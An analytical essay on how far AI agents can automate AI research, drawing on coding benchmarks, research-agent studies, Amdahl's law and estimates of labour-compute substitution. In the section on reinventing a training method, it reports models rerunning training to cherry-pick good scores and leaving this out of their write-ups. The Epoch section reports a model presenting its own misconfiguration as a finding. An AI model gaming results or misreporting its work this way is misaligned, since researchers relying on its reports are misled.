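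Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the programming language Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner also concluded that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. This is close to Pachocki's view.

So by February 2026 agents could build a large working program after a person had made only a few of the design decisions. That is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Pachocki's remark. But the agents had excellent tests and were building a familiar kind of program, and the result became hard to change. Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The compiler built by Opus 4.5, the previous version, passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, so the models were improving quickly at this task.

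### Programs that agents have to keep changing

Flaws in a program's design may not show until someone extends the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by making agents extend their own code. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from a description. At each later one, it gets a new description and its own old code, but no record of the earlier conversation.

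In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool starts with Python files, then has to handle JavaScript and C++, and later must match patterns in the code's structure, correct what it finds, and read three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific details throughout the first version will pass the first tests but have a lot to rewrite later.

The researchers described only what each program should do and left the agents to choose its whole internal structure. They also wrote the tests and kept them hidden, so the agents didn't get the kind of help Carlini had given. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent). No model completed a whole problem.

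The second result is less damning than it sounds. Leaving aside tests carried over from earlier checkpoints, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests at 28.1 percent of them. The shortest problems have three checkpoints. If the chance of success were the same at each one and independent of the others, the chance of completing a short problem would be

0.281³ ≈ 0.022

Even if all 36 problems were that short, GPT-5.5 would complete fewer than one on average. Its main trouble was getting any single version entirely right from a written description, which mostly requires careful reading and execution. The researchers had also removed problems that leading agents could solve in one go, so the benchmark was meant to be hard.

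The gap between 28.1 and 14.8 percent is better evidence about how the programs aged. At nearly half of the checkpoints where GPT-5.5 got all the new features right, something from an earlier version didn't work, either because it never had or because the agent had since broken it.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the structure of the code directly. They gave each function a mass, which depends on its number of lines and its complexity, meaning roughly the number of different routes through it:

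mass = complexity × √lines

They then defined erosion as the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, which gives it a mass of 200, and ten smaller functions, each with 25 lines, a complexity of 4 and a mass of 20. The big function has half of the total mass, so erosion is 0.5.

Erosion increased in 77 percent of the agents' runs. It averaged 0.68 in their code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight versions. The model handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one helper function. An agent that copies a whole training file to change one schedule makes a similar mistake.

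It is less clear that this untidiness caused the failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, the erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the open-source projects. But it passed every test at only 9.2 percent of checkpoints, down from 14.8. Telling it to write a plan first also made the code tidier, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test fell to 8.2 percent. If bad structure were the main problem, tidier programs should have done better. Perhaps structure matters little over three to eight versions but much more over a hundred. Or perhaps erosion is a poor measure of design, since a program can consist of small, neat functions and still be divided in the wrong places.

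Those models date from the spring. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports September results for newer models on ten tasks from companies' private code, such as correcting bills and moving customers to a new system. The best of eight setups, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8 percent of its attempts, which is probably 31 out of 80, since there were 640 scored attempts across all setups.

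In these tasks, the companies' own programmers had already chosen the structure, and the agent had to make a change that fitted it. That takes one half of the skill Pachocki described in April, recognizing which building blocks fit. A low score suggests that agents working on a large existing codebase, such as OpenAI's, still needed a lot of checking in September. It doesn't prove that an agent would design its own program badly, because it wouldn't have to learn another company's habits to do that. The strongest models of December, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out too late for either benchmark.

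### Two research questions and six days

Research is harder to grade than software, because a bad paper can contain working code and true statements. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent the central question from each of two finished but not yet published papers, then asked an author of each paper to review what the agent wrote. This was a good test because the agent couldn't look up the answers and each reviewer had spent months on the same question.

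One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and the agent had to design a detector to warn when new data no longer resembled the data the model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, a separate budget for experiments and full web access. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

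The agents carried out the work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, and later extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they did none of the engineering. The researchers had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. By July, outside researchers had seen agents do what Pachocki described in March, and for longer than a weekend.

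The agents' judgement was much worse, although they started well. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small data sets that were artificial or hand-picked, and gave up on them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and decided to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

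When an idea seemed not to work, the agents didn't check whether their test of it had been good enough. Pachocki did almost the opposite on the Dota project, when he questioned a negative conclusion that nobody had properly tested.

An AI reviewer rejected every draft the agents sent it. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they never started over. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool, which recommended accepting all four drafts it saw. Neither agent spent even half of its model credits, so they did not fail for lack of money.

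The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The core team also acknowledges that it is known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. These possible biases worry me less because the verdicts were not close.

The AI reviewers raised most of the same criticisms. A second attempt at the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, failed in similar ways.

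The rules of the test matter more, because the agents had to produce a paper without a supervisor. A doctoral student whose six ideas had all failed by the second day would normally tell someone, who would probably say that the tests were too small. OpenAI's research intern is supposed to work under that kind of direction, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI lacks such an intern. The study's evidence on handing over a whole project does support Pachocki's limit for the models of July.

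### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could reinvent a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper on the technique. The models had to invent their own technique that beat a strong existing method.

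On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure dropped to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Part of the failure was a lack of ideas, since Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to. The models also struggled with execution. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, had probably learned about the human technique in training. Astra rebuilt part of it and got the best score of any model, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. These results count against the view that models can now carry out any idea a person gives them.

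Both of the original models also exaggerated. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the good scores. In its working, Fable 5 described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but it hardly mentioned them in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. The best of ten runs of the same program will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run, even if the new technique does nothing. In the learning-rate experiment, this could easily produce a false gain larger than the 0.003 the researcher was trying to interpret.

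The comparison holds the models to a high standard, because Owen and Bye picked a technique that had worked well enough to publish. Many researchers with 3,000 hours of GPU time would also fail to find anything as good, and nobody publishes those attempts. It would be fairer to compare the models with a typical researcher on the same budget, who might not reach 15 percent either. The study also covers only one technique so far.

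### Epoch AI's own work

In October, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

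The models were good at suggesting research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment that involved testing other models, Astra set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This error of judgement did more harm than the fairly ordinary mistake in execution, because a researcher who was suspicious of the 22 percent would have found the wrong setting in minutes.

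Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Kirgis and colleagues had seen in July that agents settled too early, and the newer models still had that weakness.

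A model fails a task in this test if it misses a single important requirement. People's first drafts often need revision too, so "none met the standard" understates how useful the models are. Fable 5.2's 82 percent is also a big improvement on the best score in October, if the two rounds were equally hard. But most of the tasks have little to do with training language models, and Epoch AI's work depends more on clear writing and charts than Pachocki's does.

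OpenAI gave a more favourable example in July, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model called Luna. Post-training is the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a short, rather vague prompt to find the training settings, choose the GPUs and run the training script. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. This looks like an example of what Pachocki predicted in April, that people would soon give models vaguer instructions. But OpenAI employee Jason Liu later qualified the claim, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that Luna's 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's contribution. Choosing settings for an established process is also a much smaller job than working out what the process should be.

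### Errors along a chain of tasks

Doug Downey, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gave a general reason in Heaven's article to doubt that success at coding will extend to whole projects. When an agent has to do several tasks in a row, its chance of getting all of them right goes down. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that they all succeed is pⁿ. For ten steps at 90 percent, that is

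0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An agent that seems reliable at each step would therefore fail at about two in three projects. To complete nine in ten, it would need to get each step right 99 percent of the time.

But a model can notice an error and repair it, as coding agents already do when a program crashes. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, the chance that a step ends up right rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. If p is 90 percent, an agent that repairs 80 percent of its errors would get each step right 98 percent of the time, and ten steps in a row 82 percent of the time.

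Kirgis and colleagues saw the agents make some impressive corrections. Five times, a main agent's helper made up or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had instructions to check its helpers' work, caught it every time. The agent working on the detector also found a mistake in its own statistics after a result had seemed to overturn its conclusion.

OpenAI's October figures allow a rough check of Downey's argument. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. If a task twice as long were equivalent to two independent tasks of this length in a row, agents would complete 0.46², or 21 percent, of the longer ones. They completed 35 percent. The March figures are similar, with agents completing 13 percent of the longer tasks where the same calculation gives 5 percent.

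Differences in task difficulty could also explain the result, even without repair. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its ten-step projects and gets each step right 80 percent of the time on the other half. It gets 90 percent of steps right overall. It completes all of the easy projects and about 11 percent of the hard ones, or 55 percent in total, without repairing any mistakes. Under either explanation, Downey's calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast, though he is right that longer chains are harder.

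His argument is more serious when the agent can't see the error. Suppose an agent chooses suitable data for a study only 40 percent of the time, never notices when it has chosen badly, and does everything afterwards perfectly. It still fails at 60 percent of its projects, and every later step will look like a success. The agents in the July study repaired broken machines but not their choice of data, even after reviewers had complained about it. Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem when they have to check for mistakes. So the few early decisions that no later test can correct probably limit a long project more than the number of steps does.

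### A problem that fits in one sentence

The best evidence against Pachocki's limit comes from theoretical computer science, the subject of his doctorate. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable as cheaply as possible and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest network is called a minimum spanning tree. A simple way to find it is to sort the links from cheapest to most expensive and add each one unless its two ends are already connected, but sorting takes more time per link as the list grows. Computer scientists wanted a method whose running time is only proportional to the number of links. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found one in 1995 that relies on random choices, and in 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness.

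On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that makes no random choices and runs in linear time. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this that month in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Their statement is very believable because they had every reason to keep the credit for solving a problem that had been open for decades.

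Solving such a problem takes more than execution. It requires finding an approach, deciding which intermediate results to aim for, and giving up on approaches that fail. Agents in the July study were bad at giving up on failed approaches. GPT-6.2 Astra may have done better partly because it is newer than any model in that study, but its problem also made failure easier to recognize.

The question fits in one sentence, and people had chosen it long before. Everyone also agrees on what counts as an answer. An attempted proof either holds or has a gap, and an expert or a proof-checking program can find the gap without waiting to see what happens next. That makes it possible to succeed through sheer persistence. If a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of a hundred, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

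1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This works only because someone can pick out the good attempt. A model could write 300 plans for a year of research at OpenAI, and three of them might be excellent, but nobody could tell which three without running many expensive experiments. Autoresearch is more like the spanning tree problem in this respect, because every change gets a score after five minutes.

The structure of a program is also hard to check, because it depends on what people will want from the program later. In the code-searching problem, an experienced person might guess that someone will ask for JavaScript, but no test of the first version can show whether that guess is good.

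Models' scores also indicate that great ability at precisely stated problems doesn't guarantee the same ability at building software, let alone designing it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but came behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that found the spanning tree algorithm, first overall on tasks from eleven fields but called it "bad at software engineering".

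Models' ability to design research might catch up quickly if AI could grade the results. A model that reliably distinguished good research from bad could score thousands of attempts, and other models could learn from those scores, much as they already learn from tests of code. In the July study, the agents' own AI reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it could recognize good research.

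## Why faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount

Even if an agent wrote perfect code instantly, a researcher would still have to choose a question, wait for the machines and work out what the results mean. Amdahl's law gives a simple estimate of how much this limits the gain. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, but it applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. If coding takes up a share c of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

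1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

times faster.

### Ten days of work

A hypothetical experiment needs five days of coding, two days of machine time and three days of analysis. An agent that codes ten times faster cuts the coding to half a day, so the experiment takes five and a half days instead of ten, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would leave five days of other work, so the speedup can never exceed 2 times.

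Each further improvement in coding agents also saves less time. If coding became another ten times faster, the researcher would save less than half a day. A tool that halved the time spent on analysis would save a day and a half.

The overall speedup depends heavily on c. If coding were 90 percent of the work, the same agent would make the job 5.3 times as fast, but if it were 10 percent, the job would be only 1.1 times as fast. Pachocki's weekend experiment was probably closer to the 90 percent case, since it involved a week of coding. A month-long training run that needs a few days of new code is closer to the 10 percent case.

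Agents can add work too. If the researcher in the example needs an extra day to check the agent's code, the gain falls from 1.8 to about 1.5. But agents also help with other parts of the job, such as watching training runs and fixing the ones that crash, so an estimate based only on coding speed can understate their effect.

### What researchers do with cheap code

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and they probably won't. In the example, each experiment used to take eight days of the researcher's own time and now takes three and a half. By working on one experiment while another runs, the researcher could finish 8/3.5, or about 2.3, times as many. People can also choose projects they used to avoid because of the amount of code required, or try several versions of an idea instead of arguing about which is best.

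In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tries to allow for such changes. Anthropic's developers were each merging eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents, and Kwa asks how much more research that implies. His model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, and assumes that researchers divide their time between the two as productively as possible. In the simplest version, the two matter equally and output is proportional to the square root of their product. Eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else then gives

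√8 ≈ 2.8

times as much output.

The estimate hardly changes even if extra code is a poor substitute for other work. Researchers would then have little use for more code, so they would write eight times as much only if coding had become at least 23 times faster. That speedup would free so much time for other work that their research output would still rise about 2.75-fold.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that each line of code is as useful as before. Agents write long code, and people ask them for code no one would have bothered to write by hand. If only half of the new code is worth counting, useful output increases fourfold and the simple version gives a gain of 2. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

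Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also finds that research could speed up by more than Amdahl's law allows. Suppose agents take over half of all research tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. People move to the other half, which doubles the labour there. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, output doubles, as in Amdahl's law. But in Tadepalli's model, plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another, and with the paper's preferred setting for this, output can reach at most about 5.9 times its original level. That setting comes from a model of automation in the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about AI research in particular. Still, the result shows that the speedup depends heavily on how well one kind of work can make up for another, such as a hundred quick experiments for one badly chosen question.

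### From writing code to releasing software

Data on commercial and open-source software is better than data on research. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) that autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent. But developers with AI started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software.

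Comparing 180 with 30 is a little unfair, because the researchers did not estimate how agents that work on their own affect releases. The 140 percent figure is a better match. If Amdahl's law explained the whole difference, and coding activity measured coding speed, a 2.4-fold gain in coding and a 1.3-fold gain in releases would imply that coding was about 40 percent of the work of releasing software. That share is quite plausible, which makes Demirer and colleagues' explanation more convincing. They attribute the difference to the later steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching the product.

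The extra software may not have been worth much either. The number of new apps in four popular app stores rose from early 2025, but downloads and reviews didn't rise to match.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

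Not all of this increase came from AI. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average increases of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

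The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. This should have made reviewers the bottleneck, but the company coped, mainly by relying less on human reviewers. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

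A company can therefore avoid the limit described by Amdahl's law by doing less of the slow step, if that step isn't essential. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is reassuring. But people revert a change only when they notice a problem with it, and He and colleagues say their data do not show how valuable the added code was.

Research code also seems to get a little less review when AI writes it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source code from 224 organizations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no detectable AI use, and the typical figure for AI-written changes was about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

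Skipping review is riskier in research than in product development, where customers complain about broken features. Nobody has a reason to revert the code of an experiment like the one with the unconnected switch.

In other respects, research should lose less of the gain than product software does. Researchers throw away much of their experimental code, so it doesn't need a launch, a polished design or years of maintenance. Even a failed experiment can tell researchers which idea to drop, whereas an app that nobody downloads is nearly worthless. The age of the code may also matter. In He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. A small, self-contained experiment is more like the newer collections, while a change to a large company's main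 training code is often more like the older ones.

The biggest difference is that a researcher needs chips to find out whether an idea works, while most app developers can test a new feature on a laptop.

### Can ideas replace chips?

A researcher who runs 2.3 times as many experiments needs 2.3 times as much machine time. If the company has no spare chips, the extra experiments wait in a queue. The researcher might need less machine time by designing experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models, or dropping bad ideas before running anything. Economists disagree about how much these methods can make up for a shortage of chips.

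They describe the problem with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into a process to what comes out. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, including agents' work. A common formula for effective research effort, here with equal weights on the two, is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(K × L). Suppose K and L both start at 1, and agents then increase labour while compute stays the same. The increase in research effort would be:

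| σ | How well labour replaces compute | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Hardly at all | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Moderately | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | Well | 4.6 | 35 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half coding. There is a limit that no amount of labour can exceed when σ is below 1, but not when it is above 1.

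The best-known attempt to measure σ produced two opposite results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If companies readily replace people with chips when chips get cheaper, the two must be good substitutes. On this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

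They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

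The second estimate is less reliable than the first. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. The ratio comes from a single news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Holding it constant implies that the number of large experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which makes a close fit partly automatic. The first estimate depends on the same guess, and both rest on only 27 observations. Anthropic has since released a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. Similar figures from other companies, over several years, would allow a much better test.

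*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued improvements to AI methods and examined which could have been developed under a strict limit on compute. Half of them would still have been possible with a limit of eight H100 chips, or of the total compute used to train GPT-2. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic row of the table, because many useful ideas evidently don't need enormous experiments. But those ideas may account for much less than half of the progress.

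Some of the most important methods help more on large computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In a training run of about 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer was as good as an LSTM with six times the compute. At 10¹⁷ operations the advantage was 28-fold, and the researchers extrapolated it to 91-fold at the scale of the original Transformer in 2017. A sixfold gain is hard to miss, so someone with a small computer would have known that the Transformer was promising. Methods that make no visible difference until the model is large are harder to recognize, and a researcher with a hundred agents and few chips would probably discard them.

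Both sides can cite DeepSeek's V3 model. According to Epoch AI, its final training run took 2.8 million hours on export-restricted chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek saved most of that compute with better methods. But the most effective of those methods work best at large scale, and the 2.8 million hours don't include the experiments that led to them.

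Theoretical papers can't settle the question, because their assumptions largely determine the answer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute drives better algorithms, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out acceleration through software alone. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need and counts only the chips that run the agents. Tadepalli uses it to test whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. In the central estimate, each doubling of research effort makes agents about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress would slow down if that number were below 2. Research kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations, and a shortage of chips for experiments could only lower that figure.

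The evidence on inventions makes the lowest values of σ implausible for small experiments, and the Transformer results make the highest values implausible for large models. Faster coding should therefore help most with ideas that researchers can test in small experiments. For ideas that need large runs, it mainly gives researchers more candidates for the same few runs.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic see the limit

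OpenAI accepts the basic logic of Amdahl's law. It warned in its September report that overall progress would probably lag behind its usage figures. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time, and calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

A security change described in the same report offers some evidence that chips are scarce. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and in the following week the computing power allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had, or could quickly produce, other experiments to run. If code had been their main constraint, more of the chips would probably have sat idle.

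Pachocki gives compute an even larger role. He wrote in his September essay that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute", and that he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries along the path of scaling. He also called the study of deep learning largely an experimental science. He saved a week of coding in March, but if he is right about compute, coding time was never the scarcest resource at OpenAI. The correlation could have another cause, though, since the companies with the most chips also hire the most researchers. Pachocki also expects recursive self-improvement, so he clearly doesn't think compute will stop the acceleration.

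Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems at first to disagree. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree to limit how capable their models become until safety work catches up. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven the growth in models' abilities in recent years more than additional compute has. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. An outside estimate by Epoch AI also suggests that algorithms are improving rapidly, with the training compute needed for a given level of ability falling about sixfold each year.

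But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He and Pachocki are mostly talking about different uses of chips. Kaplan's comparison is about how much compute goes into training a finished model, while Pachocki's remark is about how people find better ways to train one. A company could use many chips on experiments to discover a method that lets it train its next model with less compute.

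The figures for Anthropic get smaller as they get closer to measuring actual progress. Anthropic produces eight times as much code, its staff estimate that they get four times as much work done, and METR estimates that its models improve 1.9 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the fourfold claim is strong if taken literally, because it would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now. With fixed compute and σ at 1, four times the labour would double research effort, which is close to METR's figure. The match may be a coincidence, because Anthropic's compute was not fixed and the three numbers cover different periods.

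Larger training runs may also explain part of the 1.9. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested them as one explanation for the sudden improvement in Anthropic's models in early 2026, noting that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and might be about five times as large. METR also reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's own researchers.
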